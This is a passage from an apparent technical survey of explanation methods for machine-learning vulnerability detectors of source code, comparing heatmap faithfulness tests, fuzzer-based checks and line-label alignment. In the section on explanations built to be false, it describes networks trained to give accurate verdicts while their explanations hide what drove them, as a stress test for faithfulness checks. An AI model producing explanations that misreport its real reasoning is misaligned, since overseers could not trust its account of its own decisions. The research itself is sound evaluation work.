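GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every graph. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues developed in response, trains one explanation network for many graphs. It first splits the model into two parts:

Z = GNN_E(G, X), Y = GNN_C(Z)

The encoder GNN_E turns the graph G and its node features X into the final node vectors Z, also called embeddings, and the classifier GNN_C turns these into the prediction. For an edge between nodes i and j, the explanation network receives both embeddings and returns a score:

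ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j])

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network. During its training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight,

e_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. A low temperature τ brings the weights close to 0 or 1. PGExplainer runs the model on the weighted graph, compares the result with the original prediction and passes the gradient back to the explanation network.

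Once that network is trained, scoring a new graph takes one pass through the encoder and the MLP. This took 10 milliseconds on the molecule graphs, compared with 410 for GNNExplainer. Training took about 43 seconds, so PGExplainer saves time after roughly a hundred graphs. But in 2021 Ganz and colleagues found PGExplainer extremely slow on ReVeal, and attributed this to the many nodes and edges in the code graphs.

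PGExplainer clearly needs the model's internals, because its explanation network takes the model's embeddings as input, and these are activations. It also depends on the internals more than GNNExplainer does, because two detectors can compute the same function with different embeddings. The explanation network would then receive different inputs and could return different heatmaps.

Embeddings can also become too similar to be informative, which is called oversmoothing. In the three-node network, the final values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the MLP receives the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) for the two edges. If further message passing made all three values equal, the pairs would be identical and the MLP would have to give both edges the same score. Ganz and colleagues blame oversmoothing for PGExplainer's weak results in 2021. They measured the average distance between node embeddings as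 0.21 for Devign, 0.88 for their Java detector and 1.0 for ReVeal. The explanation is plausible for Devign, but ReVeal's embeddings were well separated, so any weakness there must have another cause.

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both need more than the detector's output, as do all the other explanation methods that Ganz and colleagues tested in 2021 and 2023. Neither study therefore includes a query-only method, and GNNExplainer's results in them are not evidence of what a customer who sees only a detector's outputs could achieve.

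## Whether a heatmap is faithful to the model

A heatmap is faithful if its scores reflect what the detector computes, even when the detector is wrong about the code. Nobody has the true scores for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They usually remove the parts that a heatmap ranks highest and record how the detector's output changes.

### What the tests measure

Warnecke and colleagues call this test descriptive accuracy:

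DA_k(x, f) = f(x | x_1 = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c

Here x_1 to x_k are the k highest-scored features, and c is the class that the model predicted for the intact input. The test sets those features to zero and records the model's score for c. Repeating this for larger k gives a curve. If the heatmap ranks the decisive features first, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small.

For the three-statement detector, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3), the heatmap (0.5, 0, 0.5) at (1, 1, 1) ranks the two danger signs first. Removing statements in that order gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 after zero, one, two and three removals. A heatmap that ranks the irrelevant allocation first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the area under its curve is larger.

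Ganz and colleagues adapted the test to code graphs in 2021 and reversed its direction:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| What the test removes | The top k features | The top k percent of nodes |
| What it records | The score that remains | The drop in accuracy |
| Better result | Lower | Higher |

The 2021 version also compares the detector's predictions with the true labels. If the detector misclassifies a function and removing the marked nodes flips the prediction, accuracy rises. The heatmap then scores worse, even though it marked the nodes that the prediction depended on.

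Sparsity measures how few parts a heatmap marks. After scaling the scores to the range from −1 to 1, Warnecke and colleagues compute the mass around zero:

MAZ(r) = ∫ h(s) ds, from −r to r

where h is the normalised histogram of the scores. MAZ(0.2), for example, is the share of features with scores between −0.2 and 0.2. The area under the MAZ curve equals 1 minus the average absolute score, so a higher area means a sparser heatmap. Uniformly random scores give an area of about 0.5. For one malicious Android app, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 14 features above 0.2 and LEMNA scored 2,048.

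*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) leaves sparsity out of its framework because the usual definition rewards short explanations even if they omit critical features. For example, a heatmap that marks only a meaningless semicolon would score well because it is very sparse.

Stability is the overlap between repeated runs on the same input. If T_i and T_j are the top k features from two runs, the overlap is |T_i ∩ T_j| / k.

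Coverage means that a method returns a usable heatmap for every input. Warnecke and colleagues call this "completeness", a name also used for the rule that scores must add up to a difference in output. They consider several white-box methods complete by definition because these methods compute scores directly from the network. But the plain gradient for the three-statement detector is (0, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 1), so its heatmap is as empty as the all-zero SHAP heatmap they give as an example of failure.

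Finally, run time is the average number of seconds per heatmap.

### Six methods on four security systems

The 2020 study compared three white-box and three black-box methods. Three of its four models detect malware: one uses lists of Android app features, one PDF features and one Android bytecode. Only the fourth, VulDeePecker, works on source code.

| Method | Access | Remaining score, all four | Remaining score, VulDeePecker | Sparsity, VulDeePecker | Overlap between runs, VulDeePecker |
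|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.431 | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 |
| LRP | Activations and weights | 0.454 | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.600 | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | Queries | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| SHAP | Queries | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 |

Warnecke and colleagues concluded that white-box methods rank better on every criterion and recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP. The averages support that recommendation, but the result for source code is less clear. On VulDeePecker, LIME matched Integrated Gradients and beat LRP, while the plain gradient, also a white-box method, did almost as badly as SHAP.

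Much of the white-box lead comes from the bytecode task, where apps have up to 520,000 features and only Integrated Gradients and LRP had a real effect on the output. Without that task, the average remaining score is 0.41 for Integrated Gradients and 0.47 for LIME. Input size is a likely reason for the lead on bytecode, because LIME drew 500 altered copies for every explanation, a reasonable sample for VulDeePecker's 50 tokens but tiny for hundreds of thousands of instructions.

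LIME's weakness on code was instability. Two runs on the same VulDeePecker sample shared fewer than five of their top ten tokens on average. This overlap was greater than chance, since two random selections of ten from 50 tokens would share two on average, but more than half of the marked tokens still changed between runs. On the bytecode task, two LIME runs shared only 4% of their top 50 features.

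To assess coverage, Warnecke and colleagues checked how often at least 5% of the altered copies changed class, a share they had found can be enough for a usable heatmap. With query-only methods, the copies fell short of this threshold for 66% of the samples in the Android feature task, 45% in the bytecode task and 7% in VulDeePecker. Nearly all of the VulDeePecker samples that fell short were clean snippets. Falling short suggests that a heatmap may be empty but doesn't prove it.

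The run times for VulDeePecker, measured on an ordinary processor, seem to favour LIME over Integrated Gradients:

| Method | Seconds per heatmap |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0008 |
| LRP | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 5.0 |
| LEMNA | 6.1 |

But the times for the query-only methods leave out the time spent creating and classifying the altered copies. Computing the plain gradient takes 0.00076 seconds, including one run of the detector. At that speed, running the detector on LIME's 500 copies would take up to 0.38 seconds, making LIME's total time about the same as that of Integrated Gradients. A customer of a hosted detector would also have to wait for 500 answers over a network.

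### Twelve methods on three graph detectors

For their 2021 study, Ganz and colleagues chose nine graph-agnostic and three graph-specific methods. They included only white-box methods among the graph-agnostic ones because the 2020 study had found these better for security. This excluded LIME, which had done as well as any other method on that study's only source-code task.

The table gives the area under the drop curve, so higher is better. For Devign, the drop is in the F1 score instead of accuracy, because its accuracy was close to chance from the start. Linear approximation is another name for gradient times input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and excitation backpropagation follows only positive weights.

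| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Java detector | Seconds on ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Linear approximation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
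| Excitation backpropagation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| GNNExplainer (graph-specific) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| PGExplainer (graph-specific) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 47.0 |
| Graph-LRP (graph-specific) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 33.0 |
| Random heatmap | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 | – |

On ReVeal, random heatmaps beat every method except CAM. But CAM was among the worst methods on the Java detector, where SmoothGrad did best. No method did well on all three detectors.

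Part of the explanation may be that the heatmaps for ReVeal were nearly flat. Seven of the nine graph-agnostic methods had a descriptive accuracy of 0.10 and a sparsity of 0.14 or 0.15. A sparsity that low means the typical node scored close to the maximum, so tiny differences determined which nodes the test removed first. Integrated Gradients, the sparsest method on VulDeePecker in 2020, had a sparsity between 0.14 and 0.19 on the three graph detectors. Sparsity evidently depends on the detector and how researchers combine the scores, as well as on the method.

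The composition of the ReVeal data also affects how to interpret the drop in accuracy. ReVeal classified 84.7% of the functions correctly, with precision and recall both close to 58%, which implies that it correctly flagged about 11% of all functions and wrongly flagged about 8%. If removing the marked nodes eliminated every alarm, accuracy would fall by only about three points, because eliminating false alarms raises accuracy. If it eliminated only the correct alarms, accuracy would fall by about eleven points. New false alarms on clean functions would lower it further. The drop in accuracy combines these effects without showing how large each one was, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the marked code caused an alarm.

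On each detector, the best method for descriptive accuracy was a graph-agnostic one. But on ReVeal, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which are graph-specific, beat eight of the nine graph-agnostic methods, although Ganz and colleagues write that all graph-specific methods did worse than the graph-agnostic ones.

The study nevertheless recommends GNNExplainer and PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, because their heatmaps are sparser and more contrastive. Contrastivity measures how much the types of the marked nodes differ between vulnerable and clean functions. Random heatmaps had the highest contrastivity on both Devign and ReVeal, so contrastivity only weakly supports the recommendation.

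The study compares graph-specific with graph-agnostic methods. All twelve need more than queries to the model, so the study can't show whether black-box methods are less faithful than white-box ones.

### When a correct heatmap fails

Redundant code can make a correct heatmap fail a removal test. If the test stops after one statement, the heatmap (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the three-statement detector does no better than one that marks only the allocation. If a function had ten danger signs, each sufficient on its own, its score would not change until all ten were removed.

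A second test can keep the marked part and remove everything else. Research on graph networks usually calls the two tests fidelity. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, define them as

Fid+ = accuracy on the full input − accuracy without the marked part

Fid− = accuracy on the full input − accuracy on the marked part alone

A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* calls Fid+ a measure of sufficiency, but *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) calls it a measure of necessity. "Necessity" fits better, since Fid+ shows whether the prediction depends on the marked part.

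For the code sample (1, 1, 1), with "vulnerable" as the correct label, the results are:

| Marked statements | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| The read | 0 | 0 |
| The allocation | 0 | 1 |
| The read and the copy | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Fid− correctly classes the read as relevant and the allocation as irrelevant. But a heatmap that marks the whole program gets the same perfect score as one that marks only the two danger signs. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns of this bias towards redundant explanations.

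Combining the two numbers can lose information again. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a characterisation score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. This score is zero if either part is zero, so the read and the allocation both get zero, although the read is enough for the verdict.

### The detector as judge of damaged code

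Removal tests also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. For VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues replaced the marked tokens with vectors of zeros, leaving gaps that don't occur in real code. If the score then falls, the tokens may have mattered, or the gaps themselves may have lowered it. The test cannot distinguish between the two because it relies on the score from the same detector that the heatmap is meant to explain.

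The problem also affects graphs. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) reports that fidelity becomes less reliable when the marked part of the graph is fragmented, because the network was trained on connected graphs. Zheng and colleagues found that plain fidelity sometimes scores completely random explanations above explanations that match the known answer, which makes the success of random heatmaps on ReVeal less surprising.

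As a remedy, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposed retraining the model on inputs with the marked parts removed. If the retrained model still performs well, the removed parts weren't essential. But the pattern of removed parts can itself reveal the label. Suppose an explanation method always marks the first line of vulnerable functions and the last line of clean ones. The retrained model could learn to classify functions by which line is missing and ignore the rest of the code. The retrained model also has different weights from the original, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the detector that an engineer uses.

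Robust Fidelity, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, keeps the original model and removes less of the input. It removes a random fraction α of the marked parts, repeats this many times and averages the results. For the three-statement detector with both danger signs marked and α = 0.5, each trial removes only one of them. The verdict never changes, so a correct explanation scores zero. Removing less keeps the inputs more natural, but it makes the score more likely to be wrong when the marked parts are redundant.

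F-Fidelity combines random removal with extra training. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen gaps covering up to a fraction β of the input. The gaps don't depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak its choices, and one fine-tuned copy serves for every explanation method. The evaluation then removes no more than the same fraction. If s is the number of marked parts and n the size of the input, the share of the explanation that it removes is

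α⁺ = min(α, βn / s)

With 500 tokens, β = 0.1 and 100 marked tokens, it removes at most half of the explanation at a time.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method, so they knew the correct ranking of the degraded versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. Zheng and colleagues did not test it on code. The cap on removals also leaves F-Fidelity open to the redundancy problem, and the fine-tuned copy is again a different model from the original. Running F-Fidelity requires the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted detector can use descriptive accuracy but not F-Fidelity.

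Another approach is to edit the code while keeping it a plausible program. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, designed edits that preserve a vulnerability and edits that eliminate it. On average, detectors still predicted "vulnerable" after about 84% of the eliminating edits, so they must have relied largely on code other than the flaw. A faithful heatmap would mark that other code, and one that marked the flaw would rightly fail descriptive accuracy. This test needs only the detector's outputs, but it evaluates the detector and doesn't score heatmaps.

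### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes between two ways of removing an edge in a graph network: deleting it from the graph and blocking the message that travels along it. Suppose a node averages two incoming messages, 1 and 0, to get 0.5. If a test deletes the edge that carries the 0, the network averages only the remaining message and the node's value rises to 1. If the test only blocks that message, the average still has two terms and the value stays at 0.5. The edge therefore counts as important only when the test deletes it.

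The two tests agree if the network adds up its messages and no message's weight depends on which other edges exist. Di Mauro and colleagues proved this and confirmed it on nine datasets, where the outputs of such a network differed by at most 0.00001. The simplified message passing in the first section meets both conditions. Networks that rescale messages by the number of neighbours don't. Ganz and colleagues used such a layer in their 2021 version of Devign. They removed nodes instead of edges, but removing a node also changes how many neighbours the remaining nodes have.

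Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges, one based on deletion and one on blocked messages, and evaluated each with both tests. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network, each version scored higher on the test that matched its construction, though neither version is the correct one. A comparison can therefore favour a method because it removes information in the same way as the test.

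The test on VulDeePecker replaced tokens with zeros, which may have helped LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME zeroes inputs to make its altered copies, and Integrated Gradients usually uses a vector of zeros as its baseline. A test that swapped in plausible tokens might rank the methods differently.

GNNExplainer's standard software version blocks messages. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept its edge ranking fixed and switched the test, the result changed in seven of the eleven combinations, rising in some and falling in others. Repeated runs often gave weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, the rankings did not reliably settle within 1,600 epochs, while *Hunting for Truth* used 100. This evidence comes from molecules, online discussions and artificial graphs, so the size of the effect on code graphs is unknown.

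### Explanations built to be false

A direct way to check a faithfulness test is to give it explanations known to be false. Azzolin and colleagues did this with self-explaining graph networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and a second part classifies the graph from it.

A self-explaining vulnerability detector could give perfect verdicts while its heatmap shows none of the code that led to them. Suppose its first part processes the whole function and marks the opening brace if it finds a danger sign, or the closing brace if it doesn't. Its second part receives only the marked brace and outputs a verdict based on it. Removing the opening brace may well change the verdict, so this heatmap would still score high on descriptive accuracy.

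Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to cheat in this way on four datasets. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, accuracy stayed within about two points of normally trained networks. They then counted how many of the false explanations each test rejected:

| Test | Rejected on molecules | Rejected on artificial graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | 4–5% | 15–27% |
| Fid− | 21–70% | 12–32% |
| Robust Fid− | 70–75% | 0–11% |
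| EST | 94–97% | 48–49% |

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is their own proposal. For a marked subgraph R of a graph G, it looks for the largest change in the prediction over every graph that contains R and lies within G:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), for R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

In the example with the braces, EST would test versions of the function that keep the marked brace but omit the danger signs. The verdict would flip, which would show that the heatmap is unfaithful. For the three-statement detector, marking the read gives an EST of 0, because every version that keeps the read scores 1. Marking the allocation instead gives an EST of 1.

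There are too many such graphs to test them all, so Azzolin and colleagues tested 50 per explanation. EST can reject a faithful explanation if one of these graphs is so unnatural that the network misclassifies it. EST also can't detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts. One normally trained network marked entire sentences as its explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

Some normally trained networks produced false explanations without being told to. One network classified 87% of digit images correctly but marked background pixels in its explanations, and EST rejected over 99% of them. A vendor's built-in heatmap therefore needs testing even if the vendor is honest.

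*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an explanation can pass one existing faithfulness measure and fail another. Stability across runs isn't enough to establish faithfulness either. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to a graph can preserve the prediction but produce a very different explanation.

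### Access to the model in the newer tests

The newer tests differ in the access they need, and so do the explanation methods that researchers have evaluated with them:

| Test | Access needed for the test | Explanation methods | Access needed for the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting edges (Di Mauro and colleagues) | Outputs for altered graphs | Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer | Gradients |
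| Deleting edges (Di Mauro and colleagues) | Outputs for altered graphs | SubgraphX | Queries and the number of layers |
| Blocking messages (Di Mauro and colleagues) | The network's internals | Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer | Gradients |
| EST (Azzolin and colleagues) | Outputs for partial graphs | Three self-explaining networks | Built into the network |
| Edits to code (Das and colleagues) | Outputs for edited code | None | – |

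SubgraphX is the only method in the table that can work with queries alone, and Di Mauro and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't rank it against the others. The 2020 result for VulDeePecker is therefore the most direct evidence here on how query-only and white-box methods compare on source code. That result comes from one recurrent network that reads 50 tokens at a time, and the test may favour methods based on zeros.

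## Whether a heatmap points at the flaw in the code

A heatmap can reflect a detector accurately and still lead an engineer to the wrong line. The heatmap (0.5, 0, 0.5) is faithful for the three-statement detector and the three-line program that reserves n bytes and copies 8. Changing the 8 to n repairs the overflow, but the code still contains a read and a copy, so the detector's score and the heatmap stay the same.

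Ganz and colleagues use "veracity" to mean how well the marked lines correspond to the actual task, which here is finding the flaw. They compare it to the soundness of a static analyser, whose claims about a program must be true. Judging veracity requires knowledge of the flaw from a source other than the detector. If a detector relies on coding style, a faithful heatmap marks coding style rather than the flaw, so its veracity is low.

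### Three heatmaps for one overflow

On the libxml2 bug CVE-2016-1834, a string's length overflows and becomes negative, and a later copy writes outside its block. Ganz and colleagues applied GNNExplainer, SmoothGrad and GradCAM to ReVeal's prediction and also looked at LineVul's built-in heatmap:

| Heatmap | Marked lines | What the lines do | Do they run before or at the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
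| GNNExplainer | 26 | Reserves too little memory | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 6, 8 | Overflows the counter, returns the negative length | Yes |
| GradCAM | 23, 32 | Receives the negative length, ends the new string | Only line 23 |
| LineVul | 14, 23, 31 | Checks for empty arguments, receives the length, crashes | Yes |

The best heatmap depends on what counts as the flaw. SmoothGrad marks the cause on line 6, GradCAM marks the line just before the missing check, and LineVul marks the crash. Of the three separate methods, GNNExplainer comes closest to the crash, and Ganz and colleagues argue that a test based on crashes would rank it first here.

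The paper calls line 8 a false positive, which is debatable because that line passes the negative length to xmlStrncat. Line 32 is a clearer false positive, since the program crashes before reaching it.

Removing code from the sample favours a different method. ReVeal no longer flags the code when lines 6 and 8 are removed, so SmoothGrad does well on descriptive accuracy. ReVeal still flags the code when line 26 is removed, so GNNExplainer does badly on this measure.

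The rule-based scanner Flawfinder marks only the memcpy on line 31, where the program crashes. But it warns that len is unchecked, when the problem is size. A tool can therefore mark the right line for the wrong reason, and a heatmap doesn't give a reason that an engineer could check.

### Steering a fuzzer towards the marked lines

To test veracity on a larger scale, Ganz and colleagues used the directed fuzzer AFLGo, which searches for crashing inputs. It calculates how far each part of the program is from the target lines and favours inputs that come closer. The test works as follows:

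1. An explanation method marks ten lines in each vulnerable function.
2. AFLGo searches for crashes for one hour, with the marked lines as targets.
3. A debugger reruns every crashing input and stops whenever the program reaches a marked line.

Extra checks in the compiled program made it stop at illegal memory accesses that would otherwise go unnoticed. The detectors were Devign and ReVeal, and the test programs were 65 vulnerable versions of Libxml2, 69 of Libming and 8 of Giflib, a library for GIF images. None of this code was in the training data. Ganz and colleagues ran every experiment five times and took three measurements:

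- **Crashes per path:** the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct execution paths. Dividing by paths matters because scattered targets make the fuzzer explore more code, which produces more crashes that have nothing to do with the flaw.
- **Hits:** the share of marked lines that ran before a crash.
- **Distance:** how far the program was from the crash when it reached a marked line.

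Crashes per path rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so Ganz and colleagues fitted the curve a · log(t) + b, where t is time. A larger value of a means that the targets led to crashes faster.

| Library and detector | Highest a | Next highest | Random lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libming, Devign | GNNExplainer, 2.15 | SmoothGrad, 2.14 | 1.98 |
| Libming, ReVeal | SmoothGrad, 2.16 | GradCAM, 2.09 | 1.98 |
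| Libxml2, Devign | GNNExplainer, 0.48 | GradCAM and SmoothGrad, 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Libxml2, ReVeal | PGExplainer, 0.37 | GradCAM, 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Giflib, Devign | GNNExplainer, 0.73 | SmoothGrad, 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Giflib, ReVeal | GradCAM, 0.94 | GNNExplainer, 0.81 | 0.30 |

The graph-specific methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, won four of the six comparisons. This is one reason Ganz and colleagues recommend them for graph detectors, but two of the wins were by 0.01 and 0.02. On Giflib, a fuzzer without targets scored 0.71, close to GNNExplainer's 0.73 with Devign. On Libxml2 with ReVeal, GNNExplainer scored only 0.21, lower than random lines did.

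The other two measurements separate the methods better:

| Heatmap | Access | Marked lines hit | Distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Gradients | 15.48% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 11.06% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator (built in) | Attention weights | 10.54% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | Activations and gradients | 10.04% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul (built in) | Attention weights | 9.97% | 0.084 s |
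| GradCAM | Activations and gradients | 9.26% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines | None | 8.21% | 0.124 s |

The lines GNNExplainer marked ran most often, and those SmoothGrad marked were closest to the crash. With ten lines per function, GNNExplainer's lead over chance is less than one extra line. The standard deviations over the five runs are at most 0.4 percentage points, so luck in the fuzzing probably doesn't explain GNNExplainer's lead. These deviations don't show whether the ranking would hold for a fourth library.

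A hit is also weak evidence that a line matters. In the three-line program, every line runs before the crash, so every heatmap scores 100%. In xmlStrncat, the argument check on line 14 counts as a hit although it is unrelated to the overflow.

Distance can be misleading too. Ganz and colleagues define it as the number of statements the program executes between the marked line and the crash, but their table gives it in seconds. In either unit, line 23 would look very far from the crash, because the debugger stops before the call to xmlStrlen, whose loop runs more than two billion times. Line 26 comes after the loop and would look close. Lines near the symptom can therefore score better than lines near the cause.

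A separate experiment measured how quickly the fuzzer could reproduce seven known vulnerabilities. With targets from SmoothGrad and Devign, it was about two to five times as fast as an undirected fuzzer on six of them. It reproduced the seventh in three and a half hours, while the undirected fuzzer failed to reproduce it in 24 hours. These results suggest that heatmaps are useful in a security audit, but much of the gain may come from knowing the right function, because the comparison did not include random lines from the same functions.

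### Why descriptive accuracy gives another ranking

On ReVeal, GradCAM and SmoothGrad had the best descriptive accuracy, while most other heatmaps scored close to zero. But GradCAM ranked last among the explanation methods for hits and distance. Ganz and colleagues explain this with the example of a classifier that tells boats from cars by looking for water. Removing the water ruins its predictions, so a heatmap that marks water has high descriptive accuracy, even though water isn't part of a boat. Hits and distance are based on crashes, which don't depend on the detector's predictions.

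Ganz and colleagues write that the lines marked by GradCAM and SmoothGrad are unrelated to the vulnerability. Their own results partly contradict this, because SmoothGrad came second for hits and first for distance.

GNNExplainer may succeed because it recovers something the detector has learned about the flaw that removal tests miss, or because its edge masks favour central statements regardless of what the detector has learned. Running it on a detector with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations. If it still hit about 15% of the lines, its success would not depend on the detector's training.

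The test only covers flaws that a fuzzer can reach and that crash the program. A missing permission check, for example, may let an attacker read private files without causing a crash. Ganz and colleagues point out that fuzzers and learned detectors find many of the same types of flaw, and they recommend checking heatmaps by hand where fuzzing is impractical.

### Comparing heatmaps with known vulnerable lines

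Many datasets already record which lines are vulnerable, which makes fuzzing unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between triggering lines, where the damage happens, and fixing lines, which the repair changes. In one of their examples, a program reserves 50 characters for a buffer and later copies 99 out of it. The copy is the triggering line, and the fixing lines are the allocation and the two lines that fill the buffer. They measure coverage:

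coverage = |marked ∩ labelled| / |labelled|

The numerator is the number of marked tokens or nodes on labelled lines, and the denominator is the total number of tokens or nodes on those lines. The test data came from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test programs, and Big-Vul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

Five of the ten methods explain detectors that read tokens, and two of those five, SHAP and LIME, need only to query the detector. The table gives the coverage of fixing lines when seven tokens are marked. TokenLSTM is a simple recurrent detector that reads whole functions.

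| Method | Access | VulDeePecker, SARD | VulDeePecker, Big-Vul | TokenLSTM, SARD | TokenLSTM, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Queries | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| LRP | Activations and weights | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | Activations and weights | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
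| Random tokens | None | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Highest possible | – | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The highest possible value is below 1 because seven tokens can't cover several long lines. SHAP covered the most in all four columns, so access to the model's internals gave no advantage in finding fixing lines. On real code, though, every method was close to chance, and SHAP's lead was too small to justify recommending it to an engineer.

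All five methods for graph detectors use the model's internals. GradCAM covered up to about 80% of the triggering lines in SARD when it explained DeepWuKong, a detector that works on program slices. The other four methods, including GNNExplainer, did worse than random in most cases. When they explained ReVeal or Devign on real code, all five methods covered fewer fixing lines than random nodes did.

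The repair for a vulnerability in curl, a tool for transferring data, changes `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. ReVeal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five explanation methods marked that line.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested the same five graph methods plus SubgraphX on four graph detectors. They started from the statements that a patch changed and followed the data flow and control flow forwards to collect all the affected lines. They then compared this set g with the marked set p:

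IoU = |p ∩ g| / |p ∪ g|

Unlike coverage, intersection over union (IoU) penalises marking lines that the flaw doesn't affect. If the flaw affects four lines and a heatmap marks ten lines that include all four, coverage is 1 and IoU is 0.4.

| Group in the study | Methods | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | GradCAM | Activations and gradients |
| Decomposition-based | DeepLIFT, GNN-LRP | Activations and weights |
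| Perturbation-based | GNNExplainer | Gradients |
| Perturbation-based | PGExplainer | Activations and gradients |
| Perturbation-based | SubgraphX | Queries and the number of layers |

None of the six methods did well, but Hu and colleagues found that gradient-based and decomposition-based methods located flaws better than perturbation-based ones, which they attribute to a deeper insight into the model. We can't conclude from this that access to the model's internals helps, because GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are grouped with SubgraphX, which can work with queries alone. The result also conflicts with the fuzzing study, in which GNNExplainer did best on hits and GradCAM did worst. The two results can both be correct, because Hu and colleagues compare heatmaps with the consequences of a patch, while the fuzzing study compares them with the path to a crash.

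Hu and colleagues gave the explanation methods pairs of similar vulnerabilities with different variable names, and none explained the pairs consistently. The perturbation-based methods were more stable when the detector's parameters changed slightly.

### What an alignment score of 0.12 means

Pintore and colleagues use the whole heatmap instead of only the top lines. Their Detection Alignment score compares each line's relevance r_l, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a label g_l that is 1 for vulnerable lines and 0 for others:

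DA = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)

They trained three transformer detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on Big-Vul. These are the results for the detectors that they also trained on Big-Vul:

| Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
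| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Computing any of the four heatmaps requires white-box access. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct alarms result from lines without a flaw.

The scores are low, but the table has no random heatmap for comparison. If a function has 20 lines, two of them vulnerable, a heatmap that gives every line 0.5 scores (2 × 0.5) / (2 + 18 × 0.5) = 0.09. So an uninformative heatmap can come close to the published results.

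The detectors trained on Devign's data support this suspicion. Their F1 scores on Big-Vul were between 0.10 and 0.13, while flagging every function would give about 0.1, because only about 5% of the test functions are vulnerable. Yet CodeT5 trained on this data reached an alignment of 0.138 with Integrated Gradients, much higher than the 0.078 it reached after training on Big-Vul. Since a nearly useless detector got the better score, alignment at this level reveals little about what a detector has learned.

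### Labels taken from patches

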